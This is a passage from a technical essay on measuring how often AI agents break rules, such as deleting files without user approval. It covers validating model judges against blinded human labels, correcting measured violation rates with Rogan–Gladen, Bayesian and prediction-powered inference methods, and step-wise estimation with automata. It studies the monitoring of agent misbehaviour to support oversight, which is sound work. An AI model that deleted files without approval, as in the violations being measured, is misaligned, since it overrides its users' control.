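Sensitivity is harder to measure because only real violations provide information about it. Bhasin and colleagues point out that 500 random patients include only about 10 with a disease that affects 2% of people. If an algorithm finds 9 of them, the confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 60%. An evaluator needs roughly 140 violations to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five points. At a violation rate of 2%, that means labelling about 7,000 random runs.

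Most of that effort would go into runs that could not have violated the rule. If the file system's records show that only 1,000 of the 9,330 unflagged runs deleted a file, all 20 missed violations are among those 1,000. A sample of 200 from that group would contain four of them on average, compared with 0.4 in a sample of the same size from all unflagged runs. The evaluator can also stop validating once there are enough labels for reliable estimates, an adaptive design that Ehrenstein and colleagues mention.

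### What planted violations add and risk

An evaluator can also plant violations, as Mohammadi did. If the evaluator changes "go ahead" to "not yet" in a compliant run and leaves the later deletion in place, the run becomes a known violation. A few hundred planted violations would give a precise estimate of the detector's sensitivity, but only for violations like the planted ones.

Planted violations may be easier to detect than natural ones, as the early stops were in Mohammadi's test. Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a diagnostic method on the sickest patients and healthiest controls, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation* compared published validation studies and found that, of the design features examined, sampling cases and controls separately was associated with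 the largest overestimation of performance.

Editing a run can also leave clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent refunded the wrong amount but the final reply still stated the correct one, because the reply came from the original run. A judge that read every step could notice the mismatch. When a real agent handled refunds in the same environment, its reply in all 20 cases stated the amount it had refunded.

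Estimating specificity from artificial compliant runs is just as risky. Mohammadi's rule requiring tools to appear in a fixed order raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs, but it flagged 27 of the 47 real-agent runs that the main checker had passed. A validation substudy should therefore estimate specificity from the agent's own compliant runs, including awkward ones, such as runs where the user approves a deletion in an unusual way.

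Planted violations are most informative when the judge does badly on them. If it misses many planted violations that are easier to detect than natural ones, its sensitivity to natural violations is probably even lower. A high score is weaker evidence because the judge may still miss the harder, natural violations.

### Step labels or verdicts?

An evaluator who reports a violation rate needs to know the error rates of the verdicts. These can be high even when the error rates of the step labels are low, because the effect of a wrong label depends on where it falls. For example, 50 false *delete* flags in 100 compliant runs could change half the verdicts or none.

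Mohammadi's smaller judge had the same problem. It identified the faulty step in 74% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged every correct run.

Validating individual steps instead of whole runs doesn't save much labelling either. Under the rule "the agent never deletes a file", keeping false alarms below 1% of clean 50-step runs requires a step specificity of about 99.98%. To establish this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 14,900 clean steps without a false flag, almost as many as 299 whole runs contain. Sampling steps from many different runs also requires assuming that errors at different steps are independent, whereas validating whole runs accounts for any clustering.

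It is usually better to validate whole trajectories, with a reference label for each predicate at each step. The evaluator can then apply the rule to those labels to get a reference verdict and see which detector caused each wrong verdict. If the rule later changes but uses the same predicates, the labels remain valid and only the verdicts need recalculating. Where labelling every step is impractical, a reference verdict for each run is enough to estimate the errors in the violation rate, but not to work out how to fix them.

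### Blinding the labellers

Human labelers who know the judge's verdict may be influenced by it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. Kohn and colleagues describe a study in which two cardiologists diagnosed heart failure from patients' charts, including chest X-rays. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure, partly because the cardiologists had used it to make the diagnosis.

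Labellers should not see the judge's verdict or explanation, and they should get flagged and unflagged runs in mixed order. They also should not know which agent produced a run, because they might interpret an approval more generously for an agent they trust. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, the labeller did not see the judges' verdicts or know which model configuration had produced an answer.

The substudy should include ambiguous runs. Kohn and colleagues compare studies of an ultrasound test for blood clots in the leg. Two studies that may have left out unclear scans reported a sensitivity of 100% and a combined specificity of 95%. A third, which required a yes-or-no answer for every patient, reported a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. An evaluator who drops every run in which the user's consent is debatable will probably overstate the judge's accuracy in the same way.

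### Separate agents, run lengths and versions

An internal substudy that pools several agents gives only their average error rates, which can be wrong for each agent. Goldstein and colleagues argue that differential error is the most defensible default assumption, given the uncertainty in small validation studies. An evaluator comparing two agents should therefore estimate each agent's error rates separately.

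Detector errors should also be estimated separately by run length. In *StepShield*, the model judge's score for catching rogue behaviour early fell from 0.71 on runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 on runs of 15 to 20. However, separate estimates require more runs. With two agents and two length bands, the 1% bound on false positives requires 299 compliant runs in each of four groups, or about 1,200 in total.

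Pooling groups whose error rates look alike is risky, because a small substudy can easily miss a difference that matters. In a comparison on mathematics questions, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found no significant difference in the judge's Youden index between two models. The models' true accuracies differed by only 0.3 points, but using shared error rates produced an apparent difference of 8.9 points in the opposite direction.

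Error rates are also specific to a particular version of the judge. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge model 12 differently worded prompts with the same definition of harm. For the same set of responses from one model, the measured share that was harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate, but the prompts cannot all have had the same error rates. Even with the same model and prompt, a software update can change the verdicts, as it did for more than a quarter of them in Mohammadi's rerun.

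Repeating the substudy after such a change does not always require new labels. The reference labels describe the trajectories, so the evaluator can run the new judge on the same sample and compare its outputs with the existing labels, keeping the weights from the original draw. A new agent, however, produces new trajectories, which need their own labels.

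## How can a measured violation rate be corrected?

Once a validation substudy has estimated a judge's error rates, the evaluator can use them to estimate the true violation rate from the measured one. Epidemiologists make this correction using sensitivity and specificity. A newer method from machine learning instead adjusts the judge's average by the difference between its verdicts and human labels on the same runs. Sensitivity and specificity are defined per trajectory throughout.

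### Inverting the bias equation

Collecting the terms of the bias equation that contain the true rate π gives

measured rate = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen solved this for π in 1978:

π = (measured rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator is the measured rate minus the share of runs that the judge would flag if every run complied. This difference equals the true rate multiplied by the Youden index, so dividing by the index gives the true rate. The example judge, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has a measured rate of 6.7%. Subtracting 5% leaves 1.7%, and dividing by the Youden index of 0.85 gives the true rate of 2%.

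If the judge flags violations and compliant runs at the same rate, the denominator of the correction formula is zero and the measured rate contains no information about the agent. Edwards and colleagues point out that a judge that flags compliant runs at a higher rate than violations is still usable, because the formula only needs the two rates to differ.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those values, false alarms and misses cancel at a true rate of 20%, so the correction changed raw rates of about 20% by less than one percentage point. Raw rates of 5% to 8% changed most. For example, the formula turns a raw 5% into about 2%.

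The sensitivity must also be measured for the same unit as the rate. Zhang and colleagues found that their quality gate caught about a fifth of recurring problems, and used that figure to correct the share of flagged conversation turns. They estimated that the true rate was three to six times the measured one. But a gate that catches a fifth of recurring problems may catch a very different share of individual turns, so they treat the estimate only as an order of magnitude.

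### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

Let p be the measured rate among n graded runs. Suppose the validation substudy contains n₁ real violations and n₀ compliant runs. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/n₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/n₀ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

The first term comes from the limited number of graded runs, the second from uncertainty about sensitivity, and the third from uncertainty about specificity. When violations are rare, π² is tiny and (1 − π)² is close to one, so uncertainty about specificity matters far more than uncertainty about sensitivity. The denominator inflates all three terms, so a judge with a Youden index of 0.5 doubles the standard error, and one with an index of 0.2 multiplies it by five.

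Edwards and colleagues illustrate this with an HIV survey in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive on a rapid test, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly cleared 31 of 32 uninfected people. That gives a sensitivity of 94.1%, a specificity of 96.9% and a corrected prevalence of

(0.053 + 0.969 − 1) / (0.941 + 0.969 − 1) = 2.4%

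| Source of uncertainty | Based on | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate | 225 participants | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 221 infected people | 0.01% |
| Specificity | 32 uninfected people | 80% |

The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Testing an unlimited number of people in the main survey would reduce the standard error only to 3.3 points. Validating the test on 320 uninfected people instead of 32, with the same share of false positives, would reduce it to 1.9 points.

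An evaluator who leaves out the last two terms can get a very narrow interval that misses the true rate. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) uses approximate figures from a Spanish coronavirus survey in which about 5% of 61,075 people tested positive. If the test has a sensitivity of 82.1% and a specificity of 100%, the corrected prevalence is 6.1%, with almost no sampling error. But the specificity could have been as low as 96.5%, which would put the prevalence at 1.9%. Similarly, grading more agent runs helps little if the evaluator does not know the judge's false-alarm rate.

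### Estimates below zero

If the example judge flags 40 of 1,000 runs, the corrected violation rate is (0.04 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or −1.2%. The corrected rate is negative whenever the measured rate is below the estimated false-alarm rate, and it exceeds 100% whenever the measured rate is above the estimated sensitivity.

Chance alone can make a corrected rate negative. For an agent that never breaks the rule, about half of corrected rates will be negative, even if the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. Evaluators often replace negative estimates with zero, but this makes the average too high because the positive errors remain. It also doesn't fix confidence intervals that extend below zero. In the HIV example, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from −4.8% to 9.7%.

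A Bayesian model avoids impossible values by assigning probabilities only to rates between 0% and 100%. In *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020) start with a uniform distribution for the true rate and use the validation counts to set the distributions for sensitivity and specificity. They then update all three distributions with the measured results. For the HIV survey, this model gives a prevalence of about 3%, with a 95% interval from zero to about 7%.

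Flor and colleagues compared the methods on about a million simulated data sets. The Bayesian estimates were slightly more accurate overall than the Rogan–Gladen estimates, and clearly better in the 4% of cases where Rogan–Gladen gave an impossible value. The traditional confidence intervals contained the true rate much less than 95% of the time. The Bayesian intervals performed well, as did an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel published in 2014. To calculate it, they add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the validation counts for sensitivity and for specificity, and about two of each to the main sample. For the HIV survey, the adjusted interval is 0% to 8.6%.

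A negative estimate can also mean that the validation data do not fit the evaluation, and Flor and colleagues suggest that it may then be better not to correct the rate until the error rates are clear. A Bayesian model always returns a plausible number, so an evaluator who uses one should still check whether the measured rate is below the judge's estimated false-alarm rate.

When the measured rate is exactly zero, the first term of the variance formula is also zero, which wrongly implies that the graded runs add no uncertainty. If the judge flags none of 1,000 runs, its underlying flag rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The true violation rate is then below about 0.33% if the judge's sensitivity is 90%, and below 1.5% if it is 20%. Zhang and colleagues, whose gate flagged nothing in one batch, conclude that a measured rate of zero cannot bound the true rate without human labels, because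 the sensitivity could be anything.

### Applying the correction to model judges

Lee and colleagues adapted the Rogan–Gladen estimator for use with model judges and paired it with the Lang–Reiczigel interval. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded responses and 200 labelled ones. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except in the few settings where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

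They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They had GPT-4.1-mini judge the same answers and estimated its error rates from the human votes on 10% of them. The correction removed nearly all the average bias in the win rates of six models, and its intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to be useful for a violation rate of a few per cent.

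**Allocating the labels.** An evaluator can narrow the interval by choosing how many violations and how many compliant runs to include in the validation substudy. Lee and colleagues begin with a small pilot, for example ten of each, and then aim for the ratio

n₀ / n₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) / (1 − Se)]

For the example judge, the formula gives 182 compliant runs and 18 violations out of 200. If the judge has graded 1,000 runs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 for an equal split. The formula assumes that the judge is nearly perfect, so the measured rate is close to the true rate. At a true rate of 2%, the two rates are not close, and the best split would include only about six violations, but the difference in precision between that split and the formula's is negligible.

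Finding 18 violations by random sampling would take about 900 labels, so in practice the evaluator would need planted violations or an earlier labelled collection.

**When the judge is worth using.** An evaluator with 200 human labels could use them to calibrate a judge, or could ignore the judge and simply report the share of the 200 runs that are violations. Lee and colleagues work out when the first option gives the smaller variance. If the judge can grade an unlimited number of runs and the labelled sample is large, the condition is

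π(1 − π) ≥ [ (1 − π) × Sp(1 − Sp) + π × Se(1 − Se) ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

At a true rate of 50%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% of each for its corrected estimate to have no more variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. At a true rate of 2%, it needs about 98% of each. The example judge falls well short of this, and its corrected estimate has more than three times the variance of the human-label estimate. With its sensitivity still at 90%, it would need a specificity of at least 98.6%.

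None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it. A judge that checks a definite rule could also do better than one that predicts which answer people will prefer. For example, at a true rate of 2%, Mohammadi's step-checking judge would meet the condition if its false-alarm rate were below about 1.2%. It raised no false alarms in 100 scripted runs, but that is too few runs to establish a rate that low.

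### When the labelled runs contain a different share of violations

The Rogan–Gladen estimator can use labelled runs from a different source, even if their share of violations is very different from that of the runs being measured, as long as the judge's error rates are the same on both.

Suppose an evaluator measures the example judge's error rates on a benchmark where people find violations in 50% of runs and the judge flags 47.5%. Adding the 2.5-point difference to the judge's 6.7% on the new agent gives 9.2%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct rate, 2%, because the sensitivity and specificity measured on the benchmark still apply to the new agent.

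Lee and colleagues confirm this in a simulation that fixes the judge's error rates and sets the true rate in the test data at 50%, while varying the true rate in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the five estimators compared, including the raw score, only the Rogan–Gladen estimator remains unbiased.

The protection disappears if the judge's error rates also change, for example because the new agent's runs are longer. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates within groups, such as short and long responses, then correcting each group's rate and averaging the results.

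The same approach works for a judge that assigns more than two grades, such as a monitor that rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each grade to runs of each true grade, rather than just two error rates, and inverts the resulting table. In a simulation of six grades for conference papers, the judge gave "weak accept" to 312 of 1,000 papers when the true number was 250. The correction reduced the count to 265. Five grades of misbehaviour would need a table of 25 entries, and the evaluator might find very few examples of the most serious misbehaviour.

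### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach that does not use sensitivity or specificity. Their method, PPI for short, starts with the judge's average on the large set of unlabelled runs. It then adds the average difference between the human label and the judge's verdict on a smaller set of labelled runs:

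estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled runs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled runs

The corrected estimate is the judge's average verdict across the evaluation plus the average of label minus verdict on the labelled runs, where each label or verdict is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If the judge flags too many runs, the second term is negative and lowers the estimate. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the labelled runs are a random sample from the same evaluation and the judge was fixed before anyone looked at their labels. If the evaluator tuned the judge's prompt on those runs, the judge will probably be more accurate on them than on the rest, and the correction will be too small.

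In an invented example, the judge flags 67 of 1,000 trajectories, and the evaluator has people label another 200 drawn at random.

| | People find a violation | People find none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the run | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Judge does not flag it | 1 | 186 | 187 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the sensitivity is 3/4, or 75%, and the specificity is 186/196, or 94.9%. The corrected rate is

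(0.067 + 0.949 − 1) / (0.750 + 0.949 − 1) = 2.3%

People found violations in 2.0% of the labelled runs and the judge flagged 6.5%, so the average difference is −4.5 points. The PPI estimate is 6.7% − 4.5%, or 2.2%.

The PPI and Rogan–Gladen estimates nearly agree, but both are less precise than an estimate that ignores the judge and uses only the 200 human labels. That estimate is a violation rate of 2.0% with a standard error of 1.0 point, compared with standard errors of 1.8 points for PPI and 2.6 for Rogan–Gladen.

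PPI does worse than the labels alone because the judge's false alarms outnumber the violations. The human labels mark a violation in only four of the 200 runs, so the human rate varies little from sample to sample. The judge's verdict differs from the human label in 11 runs, ten of which are false alarms. PPI's correction, which is the average difference between the two, is therefore noisier than the human rate.

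### Tuning the judge's weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on labelled runs + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled runs − judge's rate on labelled runs)

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. In between, the formula uses the judge only to check whether the labelled sample was typical. If the judge flags a larger share of the unlabelled runs than of the labelled ones, the labelled sample probably contained too few violations, and the formula raises the estimate a little.

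The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For a single rate it is

λ = [ N / (N + n) ] × covariance of label and verdict / variance of the verdict

where N is the number of unlabelled runs and n the number of labelled ones. In the example, λ is about 0.19. The judge flagged 6.7% of the unlabelled runs and 6.5% of the labelled ones, so the estimate moves from 2.00% to 2.04%.

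| Method | Estimated violation rate | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 6.7% | 0.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.3% | 2.6 |
| PPI, untuned | 2.2% | 1.8 |
| Human labels alone | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| PPI, tuned | 2.0% | 0.9 |

The estimate from the judge alone has the smallest standard error, but that doesn't account for the judge's bias. Of the other estimates, the tuned one is the most precise, though only slightly more so than the estimate from human labels alone. Adding the judge's 1,000 verdicts improves precision about as much as adding 30 human labels would.

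Whether an agent passes a safety threshold can depend on the correction method. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats certification as a statistical test in which the evaluator assumes that the failure rate is too high unless the data show otherwise. Suppose the limit is 5% and the evaluator uses a 95% one-sided upper bound. The agent passes with the tuned estimate, which gives a bound of 3.6%, but fails with the untuned estimate (5.2%) and with Rogan–Gladen (6.5%). These bounds rely on a normal approximation, which is rough with only four violations. An exact bound from the human labels alone is 4.5%, so the agent still passes.

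The benefit of a tuned judge depends on its error rates and on how common violations are. With unlimited judge verdicts and the ideal weight, each human label provides as much information as 1 / (1 − ρ²) human labels would without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

| True violation rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Value of 100 human labels with the judge's help |
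|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 95% | 129 |
| 2% | 100% | 95% | 138 |
| 2% | 90% | 99.5% | 335 |
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 226 |
| 33% | 90% | 95% | 360 |

At a violation rate of 2%, removing 90% of the judge's false alarms makes each label more than twice as informative, while making the judge catch every violation hardly helps.

Tuning can also add error, because the evaluator has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. The original analysis shows that tuned PPI is never worse than human labels alone, but this result holds only for large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate the exact error for small samples and find that tuning helps only if the correlation is high enough. For normally distributed data with n labels, the correlation must be at least 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 labels and 0.24 for 20.

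These thresholds are only a rough guide because violations are yes-or-no data. The correlation is also uncertain when there are few violations. In the example it is about 0.4, but it would have been about 0.1 if the judge had caught one of the four violations instead of three, with the same total number of flags.

### How the two families compare

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the methods when the labelled runs are a random sample from the evaluation. They prove that in large samples untuned PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen, unless the judge is perfect. Tuned PPI has an even smaller variance, and for yes-or-no verdicts no regular method can be more precise without further assumptions. Maximum likelihood, which fits the true rate, sensitivity and specificity to all the data at once, is equally precise in large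 samples.

Rogan–Gladen is less precise here because it uses the labelled runs only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence about the violation rate, which is that people found violations in 4 of 200 randomly chosen runs. Leaving out this evidence also makes the method more robust, because the evidence would be misleading if the labelled runs came from a benchmark with a different share of violations.

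The efficient estimate is also easy to calculate by hand. In the example, 3 of the 13 labeled runs that the judge flagged were violations, and 1 of the 187 labeled runs it didn't flag was a violation. Applying these shares to all 1,200 runs gives about 18.5 violations among the 80 flagged runs and 6.0 among the 1,120 unflagged runs. The total of 24.5 is 2.04% of all runs, the same as the tuned PPI estimate.

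Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated data with 2,000 items, with human labels for 1% to 10% of them. Tuned PPI typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than untuned PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned PPI intervals.

In an experiment on real Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons.

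| Method | Average width of the 90% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI, efficient estimator and maximum likelihood | 27–30 |
| Untuned PPI | 35–44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76–96 |

An interval 96 points wide rules out almost no values, but these judges were poor, with Youden indices between 0.14 and 0.46, and each labelled sample contained only about 40 to 50 comparisons. The simulations also did not include true rates below 10% or judges more than 80% accurate. For a good judge of rare violations, the ordering should be the same in large samples, but the gaps would differ.

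### Correcting a comparison between two agents

To compare two agents, an evaluator can correct each agent's rate with its own error rates and subtract. This needs two labelled samples, so it is tempting to validate the judge on one agent and reuse the results for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* derives the error this causes. If Se and Sp come from the first agent, the bias in the second agent's corrected rate is

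[ π × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − π) × (difference in specificity) ] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where π is the second agent's true rate and each difference is the second agent's figure minus the first's. Suppose the example judge has a specificity of 95% on the first agent and 94% on the second, whose true rate is 2%. The second agent's corrected rate is then about 3.2%. A one-point difference in specificity has become an error of 1.2 points, larger than many of the differences an evaluator might want to detect.

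Prediction-powered inference (PPI) has the same problem. When all the labels come from one agent, the weight that makes the PPI estimate for the other agent unbiased is 1 / (Se + Sp − 1), where Se and Sp are the detector's sensitivity and specificity. With that weight, the formula is identical to Rogan–Gladen. The precision of tuned PPI depends on having labels for each agent.

In the paper's simulations, correcting both models' results with the same error rates could bias the comparison more than leaving them uncorrected. When the true difference in accuracy was 5 points and the judge's Youden index was 0.3 on the first model, this happened once the index reached 0.6 on the second.

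Separate error rates remove this source of bias but can leave very wide intervals. On the biology questions where shared error rates had reversed the ranking, the Rogan–Gladen estimate with separate error rates had a 95% interval from −64 to +53 points. Tuned PPI with separate labels got the direction right but estimated a difference of 15 points when the true difference was 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

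On law questions, the judge, Mistral Large, overstated the accuracy of both models by about 39 percentage points. These errors cancelled, so the raw difference of 2.5 points between the models was almost exactly right. Such a comparison can mislead because its accuracy hides the large error in each model's score.

| Method | Estimated difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| True difference | 2.6 |
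| Raw judge scores | 2.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | 12.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −13.0 |
| Tuned PPI, separate labels | 1.1 |

The raw scores were right here, but nobody could have known that in advance, and they were badly wrong on other subjects. The judge's Youden index was below 0.2 for both models, a good reason to distrust any correction based on the judge's error rates. Tuned PPI was more stable because the weight it gives the judge's scores falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so the estimate then depends mostly on the human labels.

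The paper recommends estimating the detector's Youden index for each agent, and the difference between them, before using the same detector error rates for both. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, using shared rates is hard to defend, but an interval that includes zero doesn't show that it is safe. The evaluator should also run both agents on the same tasks and keep the results paired when calculating the interval, since some tasks are harder for both.

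### Choosing a method

For a single agent with a random sample of labelled runs from the same evaluation, tuned PPI is usually the best choice if the sample contains enough violations to estimate the weight. If it contains only a handful of violations, as in the invented data set, I would be wary of anything more complicated than the human labels and an exact interval.

 The judge's verdicts are still useful there for finding violations to read, even if they add little to the estimate.

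The Rogan–Gladen correction is suitable when an evaluator's labels come from planted violations, an earlier evaluation or a benchmark with a different share of violations. It requires a judge with high specificity, many labelled compliant runs, and good reason to believe that the judge's error rates carry over to the runs being evaluated. The Lang–Reiczigel confidence interval suits this correction better than the usual interval, which is often too narrow.

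A Bayesian model is a good alternative when the corrected rate is close to zero, or when the evaluator has outside knowledge about the judge but few labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses outside knowledge to bound the judge's error rates while fitting the failure rate by maximum likelihood. This reduced the variance most when labels were scarce, but it introduced a small bias, which could be much larger if the bounds were wrong.

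Correction can also make a single estimate less accurate. If a third of runs are violations, the example judge's errors cancel, and its raw rate on 1,000 runs is typically off by about 1.5 percentage points. A Rogan–Gladen correction based on 200 random labels is off by about 2.7. If only 2% of runs are violations, the raw rate is off by almost 5 points and the corrected rate by about 2. An evaluator can't tell from the judge's verdicts alone which case applies, so human labels are necessary even when the correction turns out to be small.

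## Can errors be corrected step by step before the verdict is reached?

An evaluator can correct for errors before the verdict by treating each step's label as evidence about what happened rather than as a fact. Each run then gets a probability of violation instead of a yes or no, and the average of these probabilities estimates the violation rate. Correcting only the final rate leaves each run's verdict unchanged.

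To correct errors step by step, the evaluator needs to express the rule as an *automaton*, a machine that moves between a few states as events occur. The file-deletion rule needs three states: no approval yet, approved, and violated. Perfect labels would show exactly which state a run is in, but when labels are uncertain, the evaluator assigns a probability to each state and updates those probabilities after every step.

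### Combining a hidden Markov model with the rule

Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues developed this approach in *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011) for software monitors that miss events. Monitoring slows a program, so engineers sometimes switch the monitor off for part of a run, which leaves gaps in the record.

The method fills the gaps with a *hidden Markov model*, which describes a system whose state nobody can observe directly. The model has one table of the probabilities of moving from each hidden state to every other, and another of the probabilities of each observation in each hidden state. The standard forward algorithm processes the observations in order and keeps a running probability for every hidden state. Stoller and colleagues extend it to pairs of a hidden state and an automaton state. The probability that the run complies is the total for the pairs in which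 the automaton accepts the run, divided by the total for all pairs.

When an event is missing, the algorithm considers every event that could have occurred and weights each by its probability. In the paper's example, a Mars rover dispatches a command to an instrument. The next event is a result with probability 0.93, and a result is a success with probability 0.97. If a single event is missing after a dispatch, it was therefore a success with probability 0.93 × 0.97, or about 90%. If the length of the gap is also unknown, the algorithm averages over the possible lengths.

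Stoller and colleagues tested the method on a simulated rover, using the rule that every command must eventually succeed without failing first. They removed 47% of the events, grouped the runs by their estimated probability of compliance, and compared each group's average estimate with the share of runs that actually complied. The average difference was 2 percentage points. When they checked the rule on the incomplete records as if nothing were missing, the difference was 31 points.

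The conditions were favourable. The model came from complete runs of the same simulator, and the algorithm was given the location of each gap, the number of events missing from it, and the command each missing event belonged to.

The method also treats every observed event as real, so it cannot handle a detector's false positives as it stands. An evaluator can extend it by making the true event part of the hidden state and the detector's label the observation. The update for one step is then

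new weight of (j, n) = P(label | j) × sum of [old weight of (i, m) × P(i → j)]

where i and j are hidden states, and m and n are states of the automaton. The sum covers only the combinations in which the true event in j moves the automaton from m to n.

### A three-step example

Suppose a run has three steps, and the agent deletes a file at the third. The evaluator compares the disk before and after each step, so the *delete* labels contain no errors. The *approve* detector has a step sensitivity of 80% and a step specificity of 95%, and it flags none of the steps. Taken at face value, the labels show a violation.

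The calculation also needs a model of how runs unfold. Before any approval, the user approves at 30% of steps, the agent deletes a file without approval at 2%, and something else happens at 68%. After an approval, the agent deletes the file at 30% of steps and does something else at 70%.

Step 1 has no deletion and no flag. Either something else happened and the detector was right (weight 0.68 × 0.95 = 0.646), or the user approved and the detector missed it (weight 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.060).

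Step 2 looks the same. The weight for "no approval yet" becomes 0.646 × 0.646 = 0.417. The weight for "approved" combines an approval missed at step 2 with one missed at step 1:

0.646 × 0.060 + 0.060 × 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.0787

At step 3 the agent deletes the file. The weight for "violated" is 0.417 × 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.0079, and the weight for a permitted deletion is 0.0787 × 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.0224. Dividing each weight by the total for its step gives the probabilities.

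| After step | No approval yet | Approved | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 8.5% | 0% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 73.9% | 26.1% |

After step 2, the odds are about 5.3 to 1 that the user has not approved anything. But in this model the agent is 15 times as likely to delete a file after an approval as before one, so the deletion is strong evidence that the detector missed an approval. If the detector had flagged an approval at step 2, the probability of a violation would be only 0.9%.

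The answer depends heavily on how often the agent deletes without approval. If it does so at 10% of steps instead of 2%, and something else happens at 60% of steps, the same labels give a 59% probability of violation. A simpler calculation doesn't use the deletion as evidence and converts each *approve* label into a probability separately. With a 30% prior, an unflagged step has an 8.3% chance of containing an approval, so the probability of violation after two such steps is 84%.

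| How the evaluator treats the same log | Probability of violation |
|---|---|
| Labels at face value | 100% |
| Separate probability for each label | 84% |
| Forward pass, unapproved deletion at 10% of steps | 59% |
| Forward pass, unapproved deletion at 2% of steps | 26% |

The forward pass gives the right probability if its model of the agent is right. That model includes the chance that the agent deletes without approval, which is very close to what the evaluation is supposed to measure. An evaluator who assumes that the agent is careful will attribute many of its violations to detector errors. The evaluator should estimate this chance from the runs instead of choosing it in advance.

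### From a confusion matrix to a temporal formula

An evaluator may also want to predict how serious the effects of a detector's errors will be. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) calculates this for a self-driving car. The calculation starts from the perception system's *confusion matrix*, which lists how often the system assigns each label to each kind of object.

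The car must stop beside a stretch of sidewalk if and only if a pedestrian is there. The perception system labels a pedestrian correctly with probability 10/15, and mislabels one as another object with probability 2/15 and as an empty sidewalk with probability 3/15. For each position and speed of the car, the algorithm goes through the possible labels, finds the controller's response to each, and adds the label's probability to the corresponding transition. This produces a Markov chain, which moves between visible states with fixed probabilities. Standard software then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the temporal formula.

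If the car starts at its top speed of 10, it must slow down at every step to stop in time. The labels "pedestrian" and "object" both make it slow down, so mistaking the pedestrian for an object is harmless at the first nine steps. At the tenth, the same mistake causes a violation, so the label must be "pedestrian". The probability that all ten labels meet these conditions is (12/15)^9 × 10/15, or about 9%. (The paper gives 0.895, apparently a misplaced decimal point.)

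Badithela and colleagues also varied the balance between sensitivity and positive predictive value. Higher sensitivity to pedestrians made the car more likely to stop for them, but also to stop when nobody was there. Maximising either measure alone could not satisfy all the rules.

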